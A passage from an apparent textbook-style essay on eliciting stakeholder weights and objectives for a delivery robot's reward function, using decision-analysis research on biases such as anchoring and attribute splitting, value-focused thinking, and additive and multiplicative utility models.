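Fischer's explanation is that people pay more attention to ranges when a question makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. This is a good reason to prefer swing and trade-off questions, but neither type of question removes the error.

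Prices have a similar problem. Baron cites a survey in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100, the larger is worth $120, so each reduction of 1 in 100,000 is worth $25 with the first device and $10 with the second. A designer who needs one coefficient per unit of risk would get a different reward depending on which device the analyst asked about.

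Baron also asked 53 people how they would trade travel time for money when shopping. They would pay about $16 to avoid an hour's travel when buying a $90 CD player, and about $29 when buying a $270 television. They seem to have judged the money as a proportion of the purchase. An analyst who asks the robot's managers what a minute is worth could therefore get a higher figure by mentioning an expensive parcel.

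### Splitting an objective

The managers could describe speed with one attribute, total trip time, or with two, the time to the customer and the time back to the depot. The choice should not change how much speed matters overall. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* by describing three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts that were described in more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat smaller when the experimenters derived weights from judgments of whole options.

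*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little. Suppose the managers go only halfway from equal weights to their real ones. With three attributes, they give safety 0.42, speed 0.32 and energy 0.27. If the analyst splits speed into two legs, each with a range of 10 minutes, the equal starting weight becomes 0.25. The managers then give each leg 0.20, so speed totals 0.40 and outweighs safety at 0.375. The split also lowers the value of avoiding a near miss from 5.3 minutes to 3.75.

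Jacobi and Hobbs built a statistical model that estimates the bias towards equal weights and corrects for it. They tested it with employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes twice, once all together and once group by group. The accuracy of the corrected weights depends on the model's assumption about which weights people start from.

The bias also varies more between people than the early averages implied. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out that averaging over many people pushes weights towards equality, so an average can show a bias that few individuals have. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) found that splitting an attribute changed individuals' weights, but could lower the attribute's total weight as well as raise it.

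Rank-order centroid weights can be wrong even if the person ranks the attributes correctly. The managers rank safety first, speed second and energy third, so the formula gives safety 0.61 and speed 0.28. If the analyst splits safety into near misses with pedestrians and near misses with cyclists, each worth 0.25, speed moves to first place because it is worth 0.30. The formula then gives speed 0.52 and the two kinds of near miss a combined 0.42.

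A reward designer should therefore be suspicious of a list in which one objective has many more attributes than the others. The engineers who write these lists usually know most about what the robot can measure, and it can measure time and energy in far more ways than it can measure how alarmed a pedestrian is.

### Anchoring on a starting point

People estimating a number tend to start from one already in front of them and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The trade-off method is vulnerable to anchoring because the managers start with one attribute at its worst level and adjust it until two trips seem equally good.

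Managers who stop adjusting their answers too early can overstate or understate how many minutes a near miss is worth, depending on the question. In the robot interview, the slow trip should have two near misses when it ties with the fast trip, which has five. If the managers start at five and stop at three, 20 minutes appears to be worth two near misses instead of three, so one near miss appears to be worth 10 minutes instead of 6.7. Now suppose the analyst uses energy, the least important attribute, as the reference and asks how many minutes are worth $2. The right answer is 13.3. If the managers stop at 10, they value each minute at 20 cents instead of 15, so a near miss, still worth $1, appears to be worth only five minutes.

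Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found this pattern among 336 people choosing an apartment by rent, distance from work and distance from shops. They calculated each person's weights twice, first with the most important attribute as the reference and then with the least important.

| | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
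|---|---|---|---|
| Most important as reference | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Least important as reference | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The average differences are modest, but for one participant the middle weight changed by 0.66. The researchers also scored random groups of five apartments with both sets of weights. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so the choice of reference would often have changed which apartments ranked higher.

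Sun and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question and computing the weights that best fit all the answers. For the two more important attributes, the combined weights fell between those that each kind of question produced alone, which they take as evidence that the procedure reduces the bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because weights fitted to both sets of answers would be expected to fall in between, and nobody knows which weights the participants would have endorsed on reflection.

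Anchoring can also affect the value functions used in a trade-off calculation. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports an experiment with 320 people in which the number an analyst first suggested as the halfway point changed the value function and the options' final scores.

### When methods disagree

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had 407 people, most of them students, think of three jobs they might realistically take and choose two to five attributes for comparing them. Each person then weighted the attributes by direct rating, swing weighting, the trade-off method, a version of AHP, and SMART, which gives the least important attribute 10 points and rates the others upwards from 10. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants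 and gave the same full ranking for 56%. The ranking therefore depended on the weighting method for 44% of participants, which is a large share given that they had only three jobs to rank.

Direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method produced similar weights, with the most important attribute getting on average 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second most important. With AHP's usual 1-to-9 scale, the ratio was almost 4. For the robot, a ratio of 1.4 between safety and speed would make a near miss worth 5.6 minutes, and a ratio of 3.8 would make it worth 15 minutes.

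Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace much of the disagreement to the numbers people like to use. In swing weighting, 62% of the participants gave only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen's thesis gives the example of someone who rates four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 when working up from 10, and 100, 90, 80 and 70 when working down from 100. The top attribute gets half the total weight the first time and 29% the second. AHP's verbal scale had a similar problem, since people chose "strongly more important" about equally often whether it stood for a ratio of 5 or 2.33. The answers seem to have been reliable about the order of the attributes and much less reliable about the distances between them.

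Agreement between two methods does not prove that either is right. Direct rating and swing weighting agreed here, yet Fischer found that direct ratings ignore ranges. People who answer both methods' questions from the same general sense of importance will give similar but wrong weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen could not tell whether their participants had paid attention to the ranges at all.

In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) used three separate tests. They asked 200 people to weight attributes for choosing a nuclear waste site in the United States, using four weighting methods: direct ratios, swing weighting, the trade-off method and pricing out.

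| Test | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Answers given within one method | The trade-off method did worst |
| Convergent validity | Weights from different methods | Pricing out disagreed with the rest |
| External validity | Participants' weights and those of Department of Energy managers | Pricing out did best |

Swing weighting did fairly well on the first two tests and badly on the third. This counts against relying on it alone, but not decisively, because the managers' weights were only a benchmark. Officials responsible for a waste site may want different things from the people who live near it. Borcherding and colleagues recommend interviewing carefully to make trade-off answers more consistent, and using those answers together with prices. This is easy for the robot, because energy is already in dollars and the analyst can restate the managers'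 swing weights to them as prices.

### Checking an interview

Redundant questions are the simplest check. The managers' two trade-off answers imply $2 is worth 13.3 minutes. If they then say it is worth 10 minutes, one of the three answers has to change, and the analyst asks them which.

Keeney and Raiffa expected inconsistent answers to be easy to resolve because a person usually "feels fuzzier about some of his answers than others" and will give up the fuzzy ones. Baron reports some support for this from studies of how people value states of health. Participants did not seriously object to making their answers consistent, and different ways of measuring their values were more likely to agree afterwards.

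Conflicts between answers become more common as the number of attributes grows. On Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's measure, which runs from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (the least consistent possible), trade-off answers averaged 0.15 with three attributes and 0.29 with five. But consistency can be a sign that someone has not thought about the question. All 36 participants who gave perfectly consistent trade-off answers had said that every attribute was equally important.

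To reduce anchoring, an analyst can approach the same answer from both ends, first raising the number of near misses from zero and then lowering it from five. Sun and colleagues found that such *counter-anchors* reduced the bias in value functions, as did leaving out the starting number. They warn that people may overcorrect if a counter-anchor is implausible, and that repeating every question tires them. Asking people to name both amounts can also help. Baron cites an experiment in which people were more sensitive to quantity when they chose both an amount of tax and an amount of parkland that mattered equally to them than when the experimenter fixed one of the amounts.

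A second method is most useful as a check when its errors are likely to differ from those of the first, so trade-offs or prices are a better check on swing weighting than direct rating is.

Monat proposes a more radical remedy. People rarely adjust their weights to the range, so analysts should stop asking them to and use fixed global scales instead. In Monat's example, three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. On a local scale, the $200 difference takes up the whole range, so the cheapest car ranks first even though the most expensive is better in every other respect. The cheapest car still ranks first if the buyer's range sensitivity is 0.62. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the price difference has little effect, and the most expensive car ranks first.

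Monat tried both approaches on 42 people with a similar set of cars. With swing weights and local scales, 14% of them ended up ranking the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more and was slightly better, while nobody did with importance ratings and global scales. However, Monat built the examples to expose this weakness of local scales and treated the slightly better car as the right answer.

A reward needs fixed scales anyway. Monat's other suggestion, to go back to asking about importance in general, is harder to accept. The participants set their own scales, and the price they called very poor ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, so two people with the same importance weight could value a dollar very differently. Asking for swing weights on a global scale would not count the range twice, though Monat worries that it would. Converting a weight to a coefficient divides it by the range, so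 the weight has to reflect that range.

### Working with a range of weights

Analysts can't confirm that a near miss is worth exactly 6.7 minutes, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to test whether the exact figure matters. The 30-minute trip with no near miss ranks above the 24-minute trip with one as long as a near miss is worth more than six minutes. The managers' figure is only 0.7 minutes above that threshold, and several of the errors described above would reverse the ranking. If the faster trip saved only two minutes, the threshold would drop to two minutes and none of those errors would change the result.

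An analyst with a list of options can repeat the ranking under many sets of weights. A reward designer can do the same with recorded trajectories, but training will produce new trajectories that this check doesn't cover. It is safer to train a few robots with different plausible weights and see whether their behaviour differs in ways the managers care about.

The managers can also give a range from the start. Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, give the points in swing weighting a precise meaning by turning them into gambles. A score of 60 for speed means that the managers are indifferent between getting the improvement in speed for certain and having a 60% chance of the improvement in safety, with everything left at its worst otherwise. If they cannot name a single number, they may still be sure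 that they prefer the speed improvement to a 45% chance and a 75% chance to the speed improvement. Those two answers give

0.45 × w(safety) ≤ w(speed) ≤ 0.75 × w(safety)

A near miss is then worth between 5.3 and 8.9 minutes. The managers prefer one trip to another only if the first scores higher under every set of weights within the limits. A trip that has a near miss but saves four minutes is worse than a safe trip under all of them, and one that saves 10 minutes is better under all of them. If it saves six minutes, the managers' answers do not determine which trip is better.

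In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) applied the method to choosing a response to an invasive crayfish found in Sweden. An expert set limits on the weights of environmental harm, its duration, feasibility and cost, and the team set limits on the probability that each response would work. Even without exact values, they could rule out draining the water in combination with dredging, a biocide or a higher pH, because these options did badly across the allowed ranges.

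When there are only six options, ruling out the bad ones is often enough. But standard training needs a single reward value at each step, so the designer eventually has to choose specific weights within the limits. The limits still show which of the robot's later choices follow from the managers' judgment and which depend on the weights the designer chose.

### Whether there is a correct weight

Many psychologists doubt an assumption behind the word "error", that the managers have a true weight in their heads and a good interview would find it. Few managers have ever had reason to decide how many minutes a near miss is worth. Sun and colleagues follow Paul Slovic's view that people construct many preferences while answering the question, using whatever the question makes prominent.

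If people have no real weight to compare an elicited weight with, an experimenter cannot show directly that the elicited weight is wrong. Experiments do show that people's answers conflict. For example, someone who gives vacation the same weight after its range doubles has given a day off two different values. At least one must be wrong, but the experiment cannot show which, or whether either is right. Researchers who want to improve decision methods therefore define a bias as a departure from a formal rule.

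A weight can still be better or worse on this view. The managers can see what their weights imply for particular trips and revise them until they are willing to stand by the implications. The main objection is that the result may depend on the process. An analyst who starts from a high number and another who starts from a low one might lead the same managers to different sets of weights, each consistent and sincerely endorsed. Pöyhönen argues that no method should be used without a skilled analyst, but admits that nobody yet knows whether having one is enough to prevent the biases.

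This doubt applies more to the exact weights than to the order of priorities. Most of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants got the same top job from five quite different questionnaires, so their answers were not entirely made up on the spot. The managers' view that removing five near misses matters more than saving 20 minutes is more reliable than the figure of 6.7. Recording the questions along with the weights also makes sense, since the same managers might have decided differently if asked another way.

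### Disagreement among stakeholders

People also have different priorities, and better questions will not always resolve their disagreements. Suppose a group of pedestrians gives safety a weight of 0.80, speed 0.10 and energy 0.10. Under these weights a near miss is worth 32 minutes, compared with 6.7 under the managers' weights. Averaging the two sets of weights gives 13 minutes, while averaging the two exchange rates gives 19. Neither figure matches either group's view, and the choice between the two methods is arbitrary.

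Some disagreements over weights disappear on inspection. Two people may have pictured different ranges, or one may have counted an objective twice, as at Bochum. The analyst should look for such causes before treating a difference in weights as a difference in values.

The limits used for one uncertain person can also describe the remaining disagreement within a group. Sahlin and colleagues mention interest groups that disagree about how to balance management costs against ecological harm, and Pöyhönen describes software that represents a group's range of opinion as intervals. For the robot, the interval runs from 6.7 to 32 minutes per near miss. Managers and pedestrians agree that the robot should not cause a near miss to save five minutes, but only the managers would accept one to save 15.

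Asking more questions might narrow one manager's interval, but this one is wide because two groups gave clear and different answers. Someone with authority over the decision has to determine how much each group's answer counts.

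## How omitted objectives are found

The methods described so far apply only to objectives that somebody has already listed, so analysts work on the list before they ask for weights.

### Value-focused thinking

People usually start a decision by gathering options and then look for criteria to compare them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney calls this backward, because options matter only as ways of getting what people want. For example, groups developing air-pollution standards have usually focused on the parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

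In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney recommends asking people about their objectives separately, so that nobody gets stuck on the first ideas someone else mentions. He prefers to start with what they would want if nothing stood in the way. The analyst also asks what is wrong with the present situation, what other affected people might want, and what would make an option especially good or bad.

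Suppose an analyst asks one of the robot's managers to describe a terrible trip. The manager remembers one where the robot blocked a narrow pavement while it waited for a customer, and a queue formed behind it. That trip had no near misses, took 20 minutes and used $1 of energy, so under the managers' weights it scores a perfect 1.

The analyst writes down every wish and asks why it matters.

| Wish | Why it matters | What the analyst does with it |
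|---|---|---|
| No near misses | Nobody should get hurt or frightened | Keeps it as a fundamental objective, safety |
| Fewer emergency stops | They often mean the robot nearly hit someone | Records it as a means to safety |
| Fast deliveries | Customers want their parcels soon | Keeps it as a fundamental objective, speed |
| Gentle acceleration | It saves electricity | Records it as a means to low energy cost |
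| Low energy cost | The company pays the bill | Keeps it as a fundamental objective |
| Undamaged parcels | Customers want them intact | Drops it, because the damage happens in the warehouse |
| Fewer complaints to the city | People complain when a robot blocks their way | Asks again |

A manager first says that complaints matter because the city could withdraw the company's permit. If that were the only reason, the managers would not object to blocking a street where nobody complains. When the analyst points this out, they decide that they do object, because people should not have to wait for a robot. Minimizing delay to pedestrians is therefore a fundamental objective, and the managers add it to their list as the fourth.

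An analyst also has to know when to stop asking why an objective matters. Fast deliveries please customers, who then order again, which raises profits. But profits depend on far more than how a robot drives, so speed is a sensible place to stop when the decision is about the robot's behaviour.

The analyst then arranges the fundamental objectives in a hierarchy that divides each broad objective into its parts. "Treat people on the pavement well" divides into safety and delay, and "run a good delivery service" divides into speed and energy cost. Only the objectives at the bottom get weights. The means objectives go in a separate diagram that shows which ones help to achieve which others. Engineers can use them to look for improvements, such as ways to make the robot accelerate gently, but a reward for gentle acceleration would count energy cost twice.

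### Tests of a good list

Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, judge sets of objectives by nine properties from Keeney. The examples of failures here are about the robot.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The list covers everything that could reasonably affect the choice | It omits delay to pedestrians |
| Essential | Each objective is necessary for finding the best option | It includes tyre wear, which hardly differs between policies |
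| Controllable | The choice can affect each objective | It includes damage in the warehouse |
| Measurable | A clear attribute can capture each objective | It includes "be a good neighbour" |
| Operational | The analyst can get the information needed | It includes how annoyed each passer-by feels |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately from the others | Speed matters only if the customer is at home |
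| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | It includes both near misses and emergency stops |
| Concise | Very similar objectives form one group | It has separate entries for joggers, walkers and shoppers |
| Understandable | Everyone affected can follow it | It includes "minimize jerk" |

Adding objectives makes an omission less likely, but each addition takes time to weight and may overlap with an existing objective. The usual compromise is to collect far more objectives than the model needs and then cut the excess.

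### Choosing a measure for each objective

Each objective that is kept needs an attribute to measure it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) divides attributes into natural, constructed and proxy ones. A natural attribute is a scale that people already use and understand, such as minutes. A constructed attribute is a scale that an analyst writes for one decision. For pedestrian delay, it might run from 0 (nobody changes course) to 3 (someone has to turn back or step into the road). The number of complaints would be a proxy attribute.

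According to the paper, an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Complaints are easy to count, but they do not measure delay directly, because most people who have to wait will never report it. The constructed scale is more comprehensive than minutes because it covers people whom the robot forces into the road, but it is operational only if the robot's software can distinguish its levels.

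The managers settle on minutes of delay, added up over everyone the robot holds up on a trip, with a range from 5 to 0. In swing weighting, they give this improvement 50 points, alongside the earlier 100 for safety, 60 for speed and 40 for energy. The total is now 250, so the weights become 0.40 for safety, 0.24 for speed, 0.16 for energy and 0.20 for pedestrian delay. With straight-line value functions and d minutes of delay, the score is

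V = 1.32 − 0.08n − 0.012t − 0.08c − 0.04d

Adding an objective reduced both coefficients by a fifth, so a near miss still counts as much as 6.7 minutes of trip time. A minute of pedestrian delay counts as much as 3.3 minutes of trip time. If the queue on the narrow pavement delayed people by five minutes in total, that trip now scores 0.80 instead of 1. A robot that keeps out of the way, takes 30 minutes, has no near misses and uses the same energy scores 0.88. Under the old weights it would have scored 0.85 and ranked below the robot that blocked the pavement.

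### How much people leave out

The managers needed a prompt to think of pedestrian delay, and experiments suggest this is normal even when people list objectives for their own lives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in an important choice. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched these to the objectives they had written down. Ticked objectives without a match were ones the students had recognized as relevant but had not thought of themselves.

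| | Choosing an MBA | Choosing an MBA, executive students | Choosing an internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only from the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

In the first study, students wrote down 7.4 objectives on average, some of which had no counterpart on the master list. When they ranked their top ten objectives, an average of four came only from the master list. Of the students, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed the most important one.

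These students ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. Bond and colleagues therefore had the executive students wait about a week before ranking theirs. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five objectives, and 35% had missed the most important one.

The internship study tested whether people miss objectives only because they lack time. The students were looking for a summer internship at the time, and the researchers gave them a week to think, reminded them partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. They still missed more than half of their objectives. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had come up with themselves. They gave 4.7 to an ordinary objective that few of them had ticked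 and 2.9 to one that the researchers had included as an attention test, so they were not simply rating everything highly.

Lack of effort does not explain the results well either. If some students had been lazy, those who wrote the shortest lists should have recognized the most new objectives afterwards, but in the first study list length and the number of new objectives recognized had a slight positive correlation. The matching was also generous to the students, one of whom counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking contacts.

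For a reward designer, though, "half" is probably too high an estimate of the share of fundamental objectives people omit. Bond and colleagues did not separate means from fundamental objectives, and their internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who thought only of job offers may have omitted a means rather than a fundamental objective. The researchers also had no evidence that the omissions led anyone to a worse choice. But these limitations do not easily explain why so many people missed the objective they ranked first.

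The same paper reports that in 1995 Keeney began helping Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, to state its objectives. Keeney talked to 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent each of them a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

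The students had each ticked the objectives that mattered to them, but the executives only agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted. Some of the gaps in their individual lists may therefore reflect different jobs and priorities. Still, the executives were motivated and had expert help, and no single interview came close to producing the full list. A robot company would do better to ask a dispatcher, a repair technician, a customer and several pedestrians than to question one manager for longer.

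### Getting people to list more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) followed up in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, where they investigated why people omit objectives and tried several remedies. They had 94 students list their objectives for choosing a poster, showed them a longer list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had focused too narrowly and about a third said they had not thought hard enough.

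Their earlier data supported both explanations. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and checked which categories people had drawn on. In one study, people thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category, compared with the 1.84 expected if categories had made no difference. In their worst category they thought of only 0.58, compared with an expected 1.36. People had explored one part of the problem and barely looked at another. Even in their best category, they had missed many objectives that they later ticked on the master list.

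Showing people sample objectives seems to make them miss more relevant ones. In an experiment with 158 new MBA students, those who saw four samples before writing their own missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives, while those who got no help missed 7.9. The samples probably kept their attention on similar ideas. Another group got category names, such as "professional costs" and "personal benefits". Their lists were more detailed than the unaided group's, with 12.7 objectives instead of 9.2, but they also missed 7.9.

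Categories seemed more useful when people made a second attempt at listing their objectives. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added an average of 4.5 more using a set of categories. They rated the additions about as important as the originals. However, 43% of the objectives they later ticked on a list were missing from both attempts. The experiment could not separate the effect of the categories from the effect of trying again.

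In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, averaging 6.39 each. Each student then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Request | Objectives added | Increase in the list | Students who added any |
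|---|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 9% | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 43% | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 48% | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 61% | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 76% | 87% |
| Warning, then add any, with category names | 3.56 | 56% | 81% |

Most people who only reviewed their lists thought they had finished. Those who read the warning added five times as many objectives, and asking for a higher number increased the additions further. Category names made little difference once people had read the warning, and that difference could be due to chance. The students rated their additions as important as their first ideas, so the additions were not trivial. However, the table counts only the objectives people added, not those they still missed, and the experiment with new MBA students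 showed that a longer list can leave just as many gaps.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives alone, then try to roughly double the number, and only then look at categories, other people's lists or a ready-made template. The robot's managers started with three objectives, so they should be told that their list is probably missing several important ones and asked to find at least three more.

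The longer list then needs cutting. Bond and colleagues describe a decision with 30 objectives, of which 19 help in thinking up options and only five are used in the formal comparison. A manager choosing between a few options can safely leave some objectives out of the formula, because he or she still remembers them when making the final choice. A robot is trained only on the reward, so its designer should be more reluctant to leave objectives out.

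### Help from language models

Simon and Siebert tested how well a language model can list the objectives for a decision. They chose six decisions, including how to evacuate buildings, plan cybersecurity and design automated driving systems. Experienced analysts had already published a set of objectives for each. Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives for each decision, once with a simple request and once with instructions that explained the nine properties and asked for fundamental objectives only. They scored the lists from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one analyst from each original paper reviewed the scores.

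The objectives were mostly reasonable individually, with median scores of 5 for controllable, measurable and operational, and 6.25 for understandable. They scored poorly as sets, with medians of 2.75 for complete and decomposable, 3 for essential and nonredundant, and 2 for concise. Both lists for automated driving omitted speed and comfort but included means objectives such as minimizing response time. The more detailed instructions made little difference, raising 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowering six.

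For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert also gave the model techniques for thinking of objectives and had it revise its list after an expert's critique. Using both produced much tidier lists. For cybersecurity, the nonredundancy score rose from 2 to 5, while completeness rose only from 3 to 4. For drug development, completeness fell from 5 to 4.5. A reward designer who consults a model mainly to find omissions would therefore have gained little from the extra work.

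The study did not score lists by ordinary people, which would be a fairer comparison for a company without a decision analyst. Keeney looked at two of the model's lists and thought they were "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for an analysis because they included means objectives. The researchers tried some of the requests on other models of the time and found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, except that Gemini consistently produced shorter lists. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the low scores may no longer apply.

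Simon and Siebert recommend an order of work that does not depend on how good the model is. People brainstorm objectives first, so that the model's ideas do not anchor them. The model makes its own list separately, and someone merges the two lists. The model can then improve the wording while people remove overlaps and means objectives, and everyone checks the result as a whole.

People who see a model's suggestions first may not add objectives of their own. In *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025), a model inferred what users were trying to achieve, and in 97.8% of cases users chose one of its objectives instead of writing their own. They rated most of these objectives useful, so they may have chosen well, but a person can find a suggestion useful without noticing what it omits.

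Talking to a chatbot may also change the priorities an analyst is trying to record. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people spend up to ten minutes discussing with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a decision that set personal advancement against commitments to someone close. The conversations temporarily shifted the values people reported towards a more personal focus. An analyst should therefore avoid asking managers for weights straight after they have discussed the problem with a chatbot.

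### What a master list cannot recover

Whoever writes the master list can also forget objectives. Bond and colleagues drew up their first list of 28 objectives by brainstorming and talking to former MBA students. It omitted the school's ranking, support from alumni, and the diversity of students and staff, which several participants wrote in. The researchers added all three for the next study. Their results don't include any objective that neither they nor the participants thought of, so the share people missed is a share of only the objectives that somebody had found.

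Most decisions have no master list of objectives, and a new kind of robot certainly has none. The managers can borrow lists from other delivery companies or ask a model for one, but neither is likely to include a problem that nobody has written about. They can also show people outside the company recordings of simulated or trial runs and ask what was bad about each trip. Shi and Knox's workflow for designing rewards includes a similar search for objectives. A wheelchair user watching a trial might notice the robot waiting on a dropped kerb, the only place where a wheelchair can get off the pavement. The managers' new attribute would record a minute of delay if the person waited, but nothing if they gave up and went home.

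## When a weighted sum is the right form, and how it becomes a reward

The managers' weights are now 0.40 for safety, 0.24 for speed, 0.20 for pedestrian delay and 0.16 for energy. The additive model suits only people whose preferences have a certain structure, and most of the people interviewed at Bochum did not have such preferences. An analyst can check for this structure with a few questions. Even if a weighted sum is the right form, the designer has to turn judgments about whole trips into a reward for every few seconds of driving.

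### When values can be added

Near misses and trip time are *preferentially independent* of the other attributes if the managers' trade-offs between the two never depend on the levels of the others. To test this, the analyst repeats an indifference question with the level of another attribute changed. Suppose the managers find a 20-minute trip with five near misses and a 40-minute trip with two equally good when neither trip delays anybody. The analyst then asks: "Would you still find them equally good if both trips also delayed pedestrians by five minutes in total?"

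A manager might now prefer the trip with fewer near misses, because people who have already had to wait will be angrier about being frightened. In that case no set of weights will make the sum fit the manager's preferences. If there are at least three attributes, and every pair passes the test at several levels of the others, then under mild technical conditions some additive value function describes the managers' preferences. With only two attributes, the analyst needs a stronger condition.

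The value functions can be curved even when the attributes pass the test. In Abbas's example of wealth and air to breathe, the money that would make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left, so a constant exchange rate is absurd. A steeply curved value function for air would handle this. Curving the value functions doesn't help with Abbas's other example, a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, because the best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. In that case, the analyst has to redefine the attributes or use a formula that lets them interact.

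### Value functions and utility functions

The additive value function V, its square root and its square all rank trips with known outcomes in the same order, but they can disagree when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a trip that is sure to score 0.5 under V has the same average score as a coin toss between the best possible trip, which scores 1, and the worst, which scores 0. Under the square root, the sure trip has the higher average (0.71 against 0.5), while under the square, the coin toss does (0.5 against 0.25).

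A learning agent maximizes its expected return, so it treats the return as a utility. If the return is V, the robot will be indifferent between steady, mediocre trips and an even mixture of perfect and terrible ones, even though the managers never said they were indifferent between the two.

A utility is defined through gambles, which an analyst can also use to test a finished reward. As Abbas explains, the utility of a trip is the probability that makes a person indifferent between having that trip for certain and a gamble that gives the best trip with that probability and the worst trip otherwise. An analyst who already has a value function V needs only to ask about gambles on V and draw one utility curve over it.

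### When utilities can be added

Adding utilities requires *additive independence*, which means the managers care only about the probability of each level of each attribute, not about which levels occur together. To test this, the managers compare two coin tosses in which energy and pedestrian delay are the same in every outcome.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | No near misses, 20 minutes | Five near misses, 40 minutes |
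| Second coin toss | No near misses, 40 minutes | Five near misses, 20 minutes |

Both options give an even chance of zero or five near misses and an even chance of 20 or 40 minutes. Under an additive utility function they are equally good, whatever the weights. Managers who prefer the second option because it rules out a 40-minute trip with five near misses do not have an additive utility function.

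They may still satisfy a weaker condition. Near misses are *utility independent* of the other attributes if the managers' choices among gambles on near misses stay the same whatever the trip time, energy and delay. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the condition is *mutual utility independence*, and Keeney and Raiffa proved that the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

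1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Each u is the utility function for one attribute and runs from 0 to 1, and each kᵢ is the utility of a trip with attribute i at its best and every other attribute at its worst. The constant k makes U equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. If the kᵢ add up to 1, k is zero and the additive form applies.

Suppose only safety and speed vary. The managers say that a safe but slow trip is as good as a 72% chance of the best trip, and that a fast trip with five near misses is as good as a 48% chance. These add up to 1.20, so k is −0.58 and the formula becomes

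U = 0.72u₁ + 0.48u₂ − 0.20u₁u₂

The first coin toss has an expected utility of 0.50 and the second 0.60, which matches the managers' preference for the second. The negative last term means that the improvements partly substitute for each other. If the two answers had added up to less than 1, the term would have been positive and the managers would have preferred the first coin toss.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this utility function ranks trips with known outcomes in the same order as an additive value function with weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. Those are almost exactly the managers' weights for safety and speed when the other two attributes stay fixed. So even if managers answer every swing-weighting question consistently and their preferences pass the test of preferential independence, the weighted sum can still be the wrong reward for a robot that faces risk.

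### From whole trips to single steps

The managers judged whole trips, but the robot gets a reward at every step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe a conversion that always works in principle. The reward at each step is the change in utility that the step caused, so the rewards over a whole trip add up to its utility.

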